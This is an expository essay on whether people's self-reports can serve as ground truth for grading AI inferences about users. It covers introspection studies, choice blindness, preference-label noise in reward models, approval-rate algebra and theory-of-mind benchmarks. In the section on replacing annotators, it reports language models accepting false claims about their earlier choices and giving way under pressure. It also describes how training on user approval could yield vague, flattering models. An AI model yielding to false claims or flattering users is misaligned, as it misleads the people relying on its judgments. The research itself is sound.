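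Smith and Miller also argued that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. When they reanalysed the job-applicant experiment, they found clear evidence that readers did have access to their own mental processes. The low correlations in the table are weak evidence of ignorance in any case, because each rests on only five pairs of averages, one for each factor. With so few points, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. Averages can also conceal self-knowledge. For example, all the readers may have overstated the effect of the spilled coffee, while those it put off most still reported the largest effect. Nobody could check this because each reader rated only one applicant.

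People could not answer some of the questions from memory. In one experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, people took a dummy pill before receiving electric shocks. The experimenters told them the pill would cause palpitations and trembling, so that they would blame the pill for these symptoms rather than the shocks. They tolerated four times as much current as people who weren't given that explanation. An interviewer then told each of them that they had taken more shock than average and asked why. A typical answer was that the person had built radios as a teenager and had perhaps got used to shocks. As Ericsson and Simon point out, it isn't clear that the interviewer was asking for a memory. A participant who never compared himself with the average can only guess why he differs from it.

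A commentary published with Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, suggests that shoppers in the stocking experiment worked from left to right and took the next pair whenever it was as good as the one before. Because the stockings were identical, that rule would lead them to choose the rightmost pair. A shopper who followed it could truthfully say that she had compared the stockings for quality and had not favoured any position, but she would be wrong to say that the rightmost pair had a finer knit.

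*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in *Philosophy*, defends introspection on different grounds. It argues that sceptics have confused the decision process, which is the proper object of introspection, with the psychological causes of that process, and that they have also mistaken reasoning and looking back for introspection. Introspection may well not be at fault for what the shoppers said, but their answers are still no better as labels, because a grader who asks "why did you choose that pair?" has to use the answer however the shopper arrived at it.

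The shoppers may also have suspected that position had affected their choice but denied it to avoid looking silly, as Nisbett and Wilson conceded. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, went further and argued that the evidence as a whole does not hold up when analyzed for demand characteristics, the features of an experiment that hint at what participants are supposed to say.

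### One hundred choices between homes or films

A better test would estimate what mattered to each person and compare that estimate with the person's own report. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) did this in five studies with 1,144 US participants. In three of the studies, each participant made 100 choices between two options and then reported how they had chosen. Two of these three used imaginary homes to rent, described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, with attributes such as plot and dialogue, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had picked.

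To find out how people had really chosen, the researchers fitted mathematical models to the choices. In the standard model, each attribute *i* has a weight *w*ᵢ between −1 and 1, and the value of home A is the weighted sum of its attributes *a*ᵢ:

*V*(A) = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₉*a*₉

The probability of choosing A over B depends on the difference between their values:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[*V*(A) − *V*(B)]))

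A person with a high β nearly always takes the option with the higher value, and a person with a β of 0 chooses at random. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75, the kitchen 0.20 and everything else 0. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.5 and 0.9. Their values are 0.715 and 0.555, so with a β of 4 this person would choose A about 65 per cent of the time. Fitting works in reverse, starting with the 100 choices and finding the weights that best explain them.

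People also take shortcuts. They may decide by a single attribute, give equal weight to every attribute they care about, or note only which option is better on each attribute and not by how much. These three shortcuts combine into five alternatives to the standard model, and the researchers estimated which of the six methods each person had used. Only about 40 per cent used the standard model. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did, so they probably underestimated how well people understood their own choices. On simulated choosers, the procedure identified the right shortcuts for more than 80 per cent and recovered their weights almost perfectly.

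| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who reported their method entirely correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |
| Average correlation for observers | 0.63 | not tested | 0.32 |

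About half of the people choosing homes relied on one attribute and only had to name it to get a perfect correlation. Leaving them out makes little difference (second row). People were worse at describing their method. Guessing would have given a fully correct answer about 17 per cent of the time. People did two or three times better than that, but more than half still got some part wrong.

In the other two studies, each observer watched all 100 choices of a single participant, clicked on the same option each time, and then reported the weights and method the participant seemed to have used. The observers earned a bonus for accuracy, while the original participants did not. The participants still knew their own weights better and were 24 to 35 per cent more likely to name the right method. These observers had far more information than Nisbett and Wilson's observers, who had only a summary,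 and more than most annotators have when reading somebody's messages.

This result contradicts the strongest part of Nisbett and Wilson's argument. They would have expected participants to do well, because the causes were easy to see and were sensible reasons for choosing a home, but they would have expected observers to do equally well. The participants' advantage might come from past experience rather than introspection, since someone could already know that she hates small flats. But participants with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were similar in age and background to the person they watched. For a grader, it matters little whether the extra information came from introspection or memory, as long as the person has it and the observer does not.

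Specialists had not expected this. When Morris and colleagues described the home-rental task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation between reported and fitted weights, their average prediction was 0.44. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by three of them. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, with an average of 0.32. Yet the decision scientists predicted almost exactly how many participants would describe their own method correctly.

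A project that collects labels from ordinary users should expect lower accuracy than these studies found. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't tell them they would have to report it. They set out the attributes in a table and dropped about a fifth of the recruits in the three main studies for reasons such as inattention or contradictory answers. Accuracy among those who remained ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. No measure the researchers tried, including questionnaires about how introspective people are, reliably predicted who would be accurate, so a project could not reliably select accurate people by asking how well they know themselves.

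The task also involved nothing embarrassing. It is easier to admit choosing a home for its kitchen than choosing a job candidate for her looks. Morris and colleagues caution that when choosing between people, participants may prefer not to know their own biases, or may know them and not want to say. The study did not test motives either. A participant could correctly report that size had mattered most but be wrong about why he wanted a big house.

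Research on implicit attitudes tests self-knowledge on somewhat more uncomfortable subjects. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly someone pairs, for example, photographs of a social group with pleasant or unpleasant words, and psychologists have often described it as revealing attitudes people do not know they have. In *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2014), Hahn, Judd and colleagues asked people to predict their results on five such tests, each about a different group, and the predictions were surprisingly accurate. A later meta-analysis of 17 studies supports the finding that people can predict the pattern of their own results. Part of this accuracy could be what Cronbach called stereotype accuracy, since someone who knows which groups most people favour can guess a typical pattern. But Hahn and colleagues found that people's predictions also reflected insight into their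 own responses. The test measures only associations, so predicting the score well is not the same as knowing one's motive for a particular act.

### Reporting a thought while having it

Ericsson and Simon proposed an account of when to trust what people say about their thinking. People can put into words whatever they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory. Some of it passes into long-term memory, but they may later recall it incompletely or confuse it with something similar. A skill practised until it is automatic leaves only its result in memory, so a fluent reader cannot say how she recognised a word. If a question asks about something the person never attended to, they can only infer an answer.

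A concurrent report, given during the act, has an advantage over a retrospective one, given afterwards from memory. The standard method is to have people think aloud, saying whatever passes through their minds without explaining or justifying it. Explaining would make them consider things they might otherwise have ignored.

Ericsson and Simon review an experiment that tested stated plans directly. Earlier researchers had claimed that people sorting illustrated cards stated one rule and followed another. Dulany and O'Connell repeated the experiment in 1963 and traced the apparent mismatch to lucky guesses and to rules that were ambiguous for the cards in question. In 34,408 trials, people only put the card somewhere other than where they had said 11 times. The plans were simple and people carried them out within moments, so this is about the most favourable case for self-report.

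Concurrent reports have gaps, however. People tend to fall silent when a task gets difficult and may not mention a brief thought. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's advice that such a record is relatively reliable for what it contains but not for what it omits. If a user thinks aloud while writing to a chatbot and never mentions looking for a job, that is weak evidence that she isn't looking for one.

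Thinking aloud may also change how people think. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, compared thinking aloud with working silently on four kinds of problem. Thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when people had to pick the gamble with the higher expected payoff, and lowered it by 14 points when they added three-digit numbers in their heads. It had no significant effect on accuracy in anagrams or visual pattern puzzles. The researchers suggest that people comparing gambles may do tedious multiplication they would otherwise skip because they know someone is listening, and that talking may compete with addition for mental resources. Each comparison had only six people per condition, though each person solved 45 problems.

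Fox, Ericsson and Best's 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, is more reassuring. Thinking aloud made people slower but had almost no average effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03). Asking people to describe or explain their thoughts did change performance, usually for the better. But an average near zero can hide opposite effects on different tasks, such as those on the gambles and the addition, so Russo and colleagues' recommendation to include a silent comparison group still makes sense for a new kind of task.

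Russo and colleagues also had people solve problems silently and report their thoughts immediately afterwards. When they could see only their own answer, they made 25 per cent fewer statements about addition problems and 74 per cent fewer about pattern puzzles than people who had talked while working. They also left out 82 per cent of the early steps but only 30 per cent of the final ones.

People made more statements when they were shown the original problem again, but they did not necessarily remember more. For addition, they averaged 13.3 statements per problem, compared with 10.1 for people who had talked while adding. The researchers took this as a sign of fabrication, because anyone who can see the numbers can reconstruct the steps of a sum. Some of the extra statements may have been real thoughts that the other group had no time to voice. Without a perfect record of what either group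 thought, the experiment cannot establish how many statements were invented.

### "What were you trying to do?" and "why did you do it?"

These results concern the steps of a task whose goal the experimenters had set. A goal should usually be easier to report than the steps, because people tend to keep it in mind while they act. The woman can tell a chatbot what she is trying to do while she is typing, because she still has the goal in mind. If a researcher asks her two days later why she wrote the message, she may fill gaps in her memory with the usual reasons people ask about trains.

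The two questions differ in content as well as timing. "Why?" can ask for a purpose, as in Anscombe's chain of goals, and the woman can answer with authority, "to be in the city by half past nine." It can also ask for a cause, which Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers failed to identify. Asked "Why did you ask me rather than look at the timetable?", she might confidently say that it saved time when the real cause was that the chat window was already open. An evaluation that pools both kinds of answer as "user intent" mixes labels of very different quality.

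| Question to the user | What the answer draws on | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| "What are you trying to do?", during the task | The goal currently in mind | The question interrupts the task or changes it |
| "What were you trying to do?", straight afterwards | Fresh memory of the goal | The system's reply has already influenced the answer |
| "Why did you do it?", straight afterwards | A remembered purpose, or a theory about causes | The grader cannot tell which of the two it is |
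| "Why did you do it?", days later | Partial memory, later events and theories | The answer becomes more stereotyped |

The risk in the second row is especially relevant to systems that give advice. In a 1973 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, Goethals and Reckman recorded high-school students' opinions on busing children to different schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, some of the students discussed the subject with a persuasive student who was secretly working for the researchers. Many changed their minds. The researchers then asked them to recall their original opinions and reminded them that the original answers were on file. Those who had started out in favour of busing still remembered having been, on average, against it. Students who had not joined the discussion remembered their opinions accurately.

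A chatbot could have the same effect. Suppose it persuades the woman to take an earlier train and then asks what she wanted when she wrote to it. She may sincerely reply that she wanted to know which train to take, and the chatbot will get credit for inferring that goal. Recording her goal before the chatbot replies would prevent this.

The wording of a question also affects how much the answer can be trusted. Ericsson and Simon compare three kinds of evidence that someone solving a problem had a particular subgoal. The weakest is a "yes" to a question that names the subgoal, because the person could say it without remembering anything. Naming the subgoal in reply to an open question is better, and mentioning it without any prompt is better still. "Were you preparing for a job interview?" would therefore be a poor way to check the chatbot's guess, because it tells the user what the guess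 is. Asking an open question first would show whether she mentions an interview on her own, and the specific question could follow.

### People who know and do not say

Even a well-timed, open question fails if the person doesn't want to answer it honestly. Failed introspection is a different problem, but it can produce the same answer. A shopper who says that position did not affect her choice may believe it, or she may suspect that it did and feel foolish admitting it. Psychologists call a sincere but false account confabulation. In experiments on choice blindness, for example, people defend choices they never made. Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. It ranges from mild shading to deliberate lies, and people sometimes come to believe their own flattering version.

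The remedies differ as well. Asking sooner helps someone who would forget, but may do nothing for someone who has a reason to hide the truth. Letting people answer anonymously, or on a screen instead of to an interviewer, gives them less reason to hide it, but doesn't help if they don't know it. Comparing anonymous answers with named ones is therefore a partial test of whether people are hiding something. If the answers differ, some people probably knew more than they had said. If the answers are the same, people may be honest, mistaken or still unwilling to trust the promise of anonymity.

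People are likely to conceal their intentions most in the cases that evaluators most want to catch. A man who asks a chatbot about a colleague's daily routine in order to stalk her has good reason to say that he is planning a surprise party. If evaluators treat his answer as ground truth, they will mark a system wrong for correctly inferring that he intends to stalk her.

Survey researchers can sometimes measure how common such concealment is without exposing anyone. In one version of a method that the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, each person tosses a coin in private before answering a sensitive question, such as whether they are secretly looking for a new job. Anyone who gets heads says "yes" regardless, and anyone who gets tails tells the truth. If π is the true share of job-seekers, the expected share of "yes" answers is

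½ + ½π

If 60 people in 100 say "yes", π is about 20 per cent. Nobody can tell which of the 60 are job-seekers, so the method cannot label any particular person. But it can help estimate *e*, the label error rate. If only 5 per cent of a similar group admit to job-hunting when asked directly, about 15 per cent of the direct answers are probably false.

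## Experiments in which people defend choices they did not make

The coin toss helps when people know the truth but would rather not say it, but not when they sincerely give a false account of themselves. Experiments on choice blindness provide the most vivid examples of such sincere but false accounts.

### Faces, jam and tea

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After six of the choices, the experimenter handed the participant a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of those six cases, he used a card trick to hand over the face they had rejected. He had hidden a second card behind each photograph, showing the other face. After the participant pointed, he laid both photographs face down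 and slid the card hidden behind the chosen one across the table, covering the original with his sleeve. The participant picked up the card and explained why they had chosen that face.

People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. In an interview afterwards, the researchers described the trick and let anyone who claimed to have noticed something pick out the suspect photographs. Even counting these later claims, participants detected no more than 26 per cent of the swaps. They did no better with faces that looked less alike, and only somewhat better when they could look for as long as they wanted. Before revealing the trick, the researchers asked people who had voiced no suspicion whether they would notice such a swap in a hypothetical experiment. Of those who had missed every swap, 84 per cent thought they would.

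Raters found the explanations for swapped faces as detailed, confident and emotional as those for real choices. Some explanations cited a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when the participant had chosen a blonde woman, so that feature cannot have been the reason for the choice. Some fitted only the chosen face, such as praise for a smile when the woman on the swapped card looked solemn. Others, such as "she has a nice face", could have applied to either. Johansson and colleagues suggest that, on a radical reading, the similarity between the two sets of explanations casts suspicion on ordinary explanations too. But similar wording is weak evidence for this, because someone who chose a face for its eyes and someone who makes up that reason may say the same thing.

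Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, tested the idea on 180 shoppers in a Swedish supermarket, who believed they were helping with a quality test. Each shopper tasted two jams and smelled two teas. For one of the two products, the jars had a lid at each end and a divider in the middle, so an experimenter could turn them over while putting them back on the table. Shoppers then sampled their supposed favourite again and explained what they liked about it, but the turned jar gave them the one they had rejected.

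Shoppers caught about 14 per cent of the swaps at the time. The figure rises to about a third if it includes people who said afterwards that they had noticed, or that the taste or smell was a little different the second time. Even for cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, it stays below half. Yet shoppers rated the products as easy to tell apart, giving an average of 7.3 out of 10 for jam and 8.0 for tea. The researchers had promised half of them the product they chose as a present, expecting this to make them more attentive. It made no difference for jam, and for tea the shoppers who expected a present detected fewer swaps (20 per cent, against 46 per cent), perhaps because people complain less when they are about to receive a gift.

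### When the choice itself changes

People notice swapped opinions only somewhat more often than swapped jams. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg used a survey form that secretly reversed some of people's answers to moral questions. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that people noticed between 33 and 50 per cent of these reversals at the time. Some of those who missed them then defended the opposite of what they had said.

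Accepting a swap can also influence what people choose later. In *Choice Blindness*, the Lund University group behind much of this research reports that people came to prefer faces they had originally rejected, and that swapped answers to political questions strongly influenced voting intentions a week before Sweden's 2010 election. Strandberg and colleagues reported in 2018 that shifts in political attitudes lasted at least a week after the swap and were larger among people who had argued for the false answer than among those who had only confirmed it. However, critics cite Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, as evidence against a change in preference for faces.

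If people's preferences do change, it may be wrong to describe them as defending a choice they did not make. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019), in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, imagine a woman, Helena, who buys a blue dress because it is bright. The shop assistant packs a grey one by mistake, and Helena later tells her flatmate that she chose the grey dress because it is elegant. She may be wrong about what she chose, or she may now prefer the grey dress and be unaware only that she has changed her mind. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett think the second reading fits at least some of the experiments better, because it predicts that people will stick with the swapped option if they choose again.

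The second reading is more charitable to Helena but no more useful to a grader. Her report would be true of what she wants now but false of what she wanted in the shop. She would probably give the same answer if asked again next week, so a retest would make it look reliable.

### Fifty people comparing AI responses

Wu applied the procedure to the kind of work used to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators read two AI responses to the same message and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model that scores responses, then train the chatbot to write responses that score highly.

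Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and asked each to choose the better response in 20 pairs from a public Anthropic data set. After half the choices, participants saw a single response on a new page under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and had to justify their selection. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had not selected.

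Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 per cent, and 39 of the 50 people objected to none of their four. Language models sorted the written justifications by which response they referred to, without information about who had objected, and a manual check followed.

| What the participant wrote | Swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not their selection | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
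| Described the response they had really chosen | 69 (34.5%) | Praise for details about Columbus that only the chosen response contained |
| Described the response on the page | 42 (21%) | Praise for a "clear list of steps" that only the swapped-in response contained |
| Gave no traceable detail | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

One participant compared explanations of why people call Lucifer the morning star and chose an answer about the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised that answer as specific and accurate.

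Only the third row of the table contains clear cases of people defending the wrong response. Wu interprets the second row as implicit memory in people who did not consciously detect the swap. They may simply have remembered what they had chosen, written about that, and hardly looked at the page. If so, they correctly explained the choice they had made. Nine participants who never objected to a swap still described the manipulation in a questionnaire at the end. Counting them, 40 per cent of participants showed some awareness.

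This is a small study in a single setting. Wu estimates that participants missed between 86 and 94 per cent of the swaps, but that range is calculated as if the 200 swaps were independent. Each person contributed four, so the real uncertainty is greater. Many of the pairs also seem to have been close calls, since participants agreed with the data set's existing labels only 56 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50. People probably miss more swaps when they have little preference between the responses. Professional annotators often see both responses throughout, which should make a swap easier to spot.

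### People who notice and say nothing

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people in these experiments notice the swap and keep quiet. They asked 41 people to choose between colour photographs on a computer, which swapped 8 of each person's 30 choices. Participants objected to 56 per cent of the swaps. The researchers then explained what they had done and handed out a sheet showing all the pairs. People correctly picked out 83 per cent of the swaps they had not objected to, with few false alarms. Some said they had thought they pressed the wrong key or the computer made an error, and most of those who had never objected said they had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment.

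Pupils widen when people are surprised, so the researchers also measured pupil size. On average, participants' pupils were wider after swapped photographs than after ordinary ones, even when participants didn't object. The result is less clear for swaps that participants neither mentioned at the time nor identified later. The first experiment had usable pupil data for only 16 such cases and found no significant effect. A second experiment, in which 23 people chose between black-and-white faces, did find one.

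The possibility that people notice swaps but don't mention them explains the first experiment better than the second. With faces, people later identified only 29 per cent of the swaps they had not mentioned. Their pupils had widened, but pupils can respond to something odd without the person knowing what was odd, and Grassi and colleagues could not use pupil size to predict which swaps people would report. It is also unlikely that every shopper who failed to mention a swap in the supermarket was being polite. Hall and colleagues point out that many shoppers were astonished when they learned of the trick, and that those who missed it were as confident in their choice as shoppers who had received the right jar. In a thesis at Lund University, Vogel found that people still miss swaps when told to look for them. Ordinary detection rates seem to understate how much people notice, by a lot for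 memorable pictures and by less for unfamiliar faces.

Someone reading the data later cannot tell whether an annotator missed an error or noticed it and didn't report it, because both cases leave the same record.

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, showed that people can detect far more swaps if an interviewer first helps them recall how they chose. They repeated the face experiment with three swaps per person. In two, they handed over the swapped photograph and asked for reasons as usual, and participants detected the swap about as rarely as in the original study. In the third, they gave the photograph back face down and first helped participants recall what they had seen, felt and done while choosing, without justifying the choice. Participants then turned the photograph over, and they detected 80 per cent of these swaps.

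The result supports a more modest claim than the researchers' conclusion that people can gain access to their decision processes with the right help. The interview gave people more time, made them rehearse what they remembered, and kept the wrong face out of sight while they did so, and any of these could have helped them recognise the swap. Remembering which face one chose also differs from knowing why one chose it. Whichever explanation is right, an account that someone gives before seeing a possible answer is better protected from that answer's influence than one they give afterwards.

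### Was the original choice wrong?

These experiments found that people often fail to check afterwards whether they got what they chose. None of them shows that the original choice was misreported, because people pointed at a face before the card trick began, and Wu's annotators clicked on a response before the page changed. These results are compatible with Morris and colleagues' finding that participants reported quite accurately what had mattered to them in choosing a home.

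Wu's 91 per cent is not the share of preference labels that are wrong, because in ordinary annotation nobody swaps the responses and the data file contains the original click. But the finding is evidence against using a confirmation screen as a safeguard. If faulty software recorded the wrong response and showed it to the annotators, most of them might not correct it.

Wu therefore had to create wrong labels for an experiment with reward models. Wu reversed the labels of a randomly chosen 10, 20, 30 or 50 per cent of about 160,000 pairs from the same data set, then trained two models on them, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of new pairs in which it gives the higher score to the response that annotators preferred. In the smaller model, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of labels reversed,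 2.5 points with 20 per cent and 4.5 points with 30 per cent. It fell to chance only at 50 per cent, where the labels are random.

The reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, shrank much faster. For the smaller model, it halved once about 16 per cent of the labels were wrong. For the larger model, it halved at about 33 per cent.

A little algebra shows how the two measures can come apart. Suppose a share *p* of annotators prefer response A to response B, and a share *s* of the labels are then reversed at random. The share of labels favouring A becomes

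(1 − *s*)*p* + *s*(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.2, this is 0.68. A is still ahead, so a model that learns from these labels still ranks the pair correctly. But standard reward models set the gap between two scores to the log odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], which falls from 1.39 to 0.75.

A smaller gap does no harm if the ranking stays the same, so Wu also tested how well the reward models picked the best of up to 64 responses. The more labels Wu had reversed, the worse the selected responses were, and at 50 per cent they were no better than random picks. Yet the corrupted models gave their own selections higher scores as the number of candidates grew. Wu measured quality with the reward model trained on the original labels rather than with human ratings, so the test shows how far the corrupted models diverged from that model.

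The effect of wrong labels also depends on which labels are wrong. Reversing the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing the 30 per cent with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Annotators' choices are presumably also least stable on pairs with small margins. Measuring how unstable they are would require giving annotators the same pairs twice, which Wu lists as future work.

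Replacing the annotators with language models would not obviously help. Wu told fifteen models, none of them now current, that they had preferred a response they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the false claim, while the other six accepted it in 4 to 33 per cent of cases. When Wu told models that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider, the typical model gave way in about 91 per cent of cases.

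### Asking users whether an inference is right

A common way to evaluate an AI's inferences about people is to show each person what the system inferred and ask whether it is correct. People should be more accurate here than in choice blindness experiments, because nobody is tricking them, the subject is their own life, and they are given the chance to disagree. We therefore cannot use detection rates from the face and jam experiments to estimate how often users would accept a false inference. Both methods still share a weakness in the order of events, since the user sees the system's answer before giving their own.

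*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 18 regular ChatGPT users. The software read up to 100 of each person's recent conversations and produced about 400 inferences per person on matters such as identity, relationships and goals. Each participant rated about twelve of these. The participant picked half because they stood out, and the software picked the rest because it scored them as the most sensitive. Participants rated 215 inferences in total, and for 77.2 per cent of them agreed or strongly agreed that the inference was accurate.

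Participants did reject some inferences. One had pasted in a job advertisement, and the software mistook a detail in it for a fact about the participant. Another complained that the software had inferred a habit from a single request. Participants could also see the messages behind each inference, which makes such mistakes easier to catch. But the researchers wanted to know which inferences people find acceptable, not how many are true, so they had no independent record to check the ratings against and included no inferences they knew to be false. The 215 inferences were also chosen for being striking or sensitive, so they are not a fair sample of the more than 7,000 that the software produced. The 77.2 per cent is an approval rate, and how much of it reflects accuracy is unknown.

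A 1949 paper by the psychologist Bertram Forer gives a reason for caution about using people's agreement to grade inferences about them. Forer gave his students a personality test and, a week later, handed each of them what looked like an individual profile. All 39 students received the same text, which he had put together largely from a newsstand astrology book. It told them, for instance, that they were sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved. On average, they rated how well it described them at about 4.3 out of 5.

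The description did fit the students, since nearly everyone is sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved, but they mistook a description of people in general for one of themselves in particular. This is Cronbach's stereotype accuracy from the perspective of the person being described. If a chatbot told the woman on the 8:15 that she wants more from her career than her present job offers, she might be impressed, but half the passengers in her carriage might be too if it told them the same thing.

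A tendency to say yes also squeezes the scores of good and bad systems together. Let *a* be the share of a system's inferences that are correct, *h* the share of correct inferences that users accept, and *f* the share of wrong ones that they accept. Then

approval = *ah* + (1 − *a*)*f*

Suppose users accept 90 per cent of correct inferences and 60 per cent of wrong ones. If a system is right half the time, users will accept 75 per cent of its inferences (45 points from correct ones and 30 from wrong ones). If it is right 70 per cent of the time, they will accept 81 per cent (63 and 18). A 20-point difference in accuracy produces only a 6-point difference in approval, and a system that was never right would still get 60 per cent approval.

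The more accurate system gets higher approval in this example because users accept both systems' mistakes at the same rate, but real users may not. Suppose the system that is right 70 per cent of the time makes specific claims, so users accept only 30 per cent of its wrong ones. Its approval falls to 72 per cent. If the other system's claims are vague and flattering enough that users accept 80 per cent of its wrong ones, its approval reaches 85 per cent, even though it is right only half the time. A company that trained its model on this kind of approval could end up with one that makes vague, flattering claims rather than accurate ones.

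### Planting false inferences

A tester can measure *f* by mixing in inferences that are known to be false. Before the session, each user writes down some facts about recent conversations, including what they were trying to do. The tester then writes inferences that contradict these facts, in the same style as the system's own, and shuffles them in. If the woman wrote that she was meeting a former colleague for coffee, a planted inference might be that she was on her way to a hospital appointment. Restating what users wrote, as though the system had inferred it, gives an estimate of *h* in the same way. The true accuracy is then

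*a* = (approval − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

If users accept 90 per cent of correct inferences (*h* = 0.9) and 60 per cent of wrong ones (*f* = 0.6), an approval rate of 81 per cent converts back to the correct figure of 70 per cent. At the same invented rates, the 77.2 per cent approval that Monteiro and colleagues found would mean that 57 per cent of the inferences were right. If users instead accepted 95 per cent of correct inferences and only 20 per cent of wrong ones, the figure would be 76 per cent. The ratings alone give no reason to prefer either estimate.

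Planting only false inferences still gives a lower bound on the system's accuracy. Users can accept at most all of the correct inferences, so setting *h* to 1 gives the lowest accuracy compatible with the approval rate. In the example, this lower bound is 52.5 per cent. The estimate needs many planted items, however. If users accept 60 out of 100, the true value of *f* could easily be anywhere from 50 to 70 per cent, and with *h* at 0.9 the system's accuracy could then be anywhere from 55 to 78 per cent.

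The hardest part is making the planted inferences as believable as the system's real mistakes. Users will reject absurd ones at once, and *f* will come out too low. Inferences that the system made about other users will match its style, though some will happen to be true. They also provide a test for Forer's problem. If users accept inferences made about other people about as often as those made about them, the system's inferences contain little that is specific to each user, even if users approve most of them.

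Users who catch one planted inference may start looking for others. For this reason, Johansson and colleagues reanalysed their data without the trials that followed a participant's first detection. Planting a few false inferences per person, spread over many people, should cause less suspicion than planting many in one session. The tester should also tell users afterwards which inferences were false, because people who accept a wrong statement about themselves may go on believing it, particularly if they have given reasons for it.

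## Beliefs and goals set by the experimenter

A planted inference is useful because the tester knows beforehand that it is false. Testers can also set the mental state itself by writing it into a story, a simulated user or a participant's instructions. The reference answer then exists before the test begins and doesn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. It is fairly easy to establish whether a character in a story has the assigned mental state, but much harder to establish whether a participant does.

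### Stories whose author decides what is true

The best-known example is the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists began using with children in the 1980s. In the version Hu and colleagues describe, Sally puts a sandwich on a table while Anne watches. Sally leaves the room, Anne moves the sandwich under the couch, and Sally comes back. The child or language model has to say where the sandwich is and where Sally will look. A child or model that answers "under the couch" and "on the table" has apparently distinguished Sally's false belief from the facts.

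Sally cannot lie about her belief or misremember it, because nothing about her exists outside the story. In that sense the answer is true by stipulation. But the author usually stipulates only what happened and what Sally saw. Readers have to infer what she believes by assuming that she remembers where she left the sandwich, that she wasn't watching through the door, and that Anne doesn't move her food every day. Nearly everyone makes these assumptions in a story this simple. In a more complicated story they may not, and then the author has to justify the answer.

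In another standard story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label and can't see inside, so she should believe that the bag contains chocolate. In 2023, the cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent. Sam should now believe that it contains popcorn, but language models that had passed the original test still answered "chocolate". Strachan and colleagues later found that people also do worse on altered stories of this kind, though not as badly as the models did.

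Hu and colleagues point out that a model may answer wrongly here even if it can reason about beliefs. It may have failed to connect "transparent" with what Sam can see, or lost track of a longer story. As models improve, test writers add complications to keep the tests difficult, so the tests increasingly measure memory, vocabulary and physical reasoning as well.

Describing a scene in words can also change the answer. Hu and colleagues add to the transparent-bag story that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in the bag, which anyone watching the scene would take for granted. A reader may wonder why the author mentioned it and conclude that Sam must be relying on the label. The reader's inference about what the author intended then interferes with the inference about Sam.

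A model can also give the right answer without inferring what a character believes. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is out, the model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen only because people usually keep forks there.

### Patterns that human checkers miss

A crude rule can sometimes answer every question in a data set correctly. Suppose that in each of 100 stories somebody moves an object while its owner is away. The rule "name the first place mentioned" correctly predicts where the owner will look in all 100, without using what the owner saw. If the tester adds 100 stories in which the owner watches the move, the rule's score drops to 50 per cent, while a reader who follows the plot still gets every answer right.

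People who check the original 100 stories are unlikely to notice the problem, because they follow the plot and correctly confirm the author's answer. In *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*, Soubki and Rambow (2025) surveyed 16 studies that had introduced theory-of-mind tests for language models since 2020. Almost all had looked for problems that people could identify, but fewer than half had looked for patterns that only a machine might exploit. Every study that reported models outperforming people had skipped this second check.

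Soubki and Rambow then ran the check themselves on four of the data sets. They trained three small, old language models (110 to 248 million parameters) on part of each data set and tested them on the rest.

| Data set | Had its creators reported very high scores for large models? | Average accuracy of the small models |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM | Yes | 97 to 100%, depending on the question type |
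| BigToM | Yes | 93 to 97% |
| Common-ToM | No | 61% |
| FANToM | No | 66% on yes-or-no questions, 49% on multiple choice |

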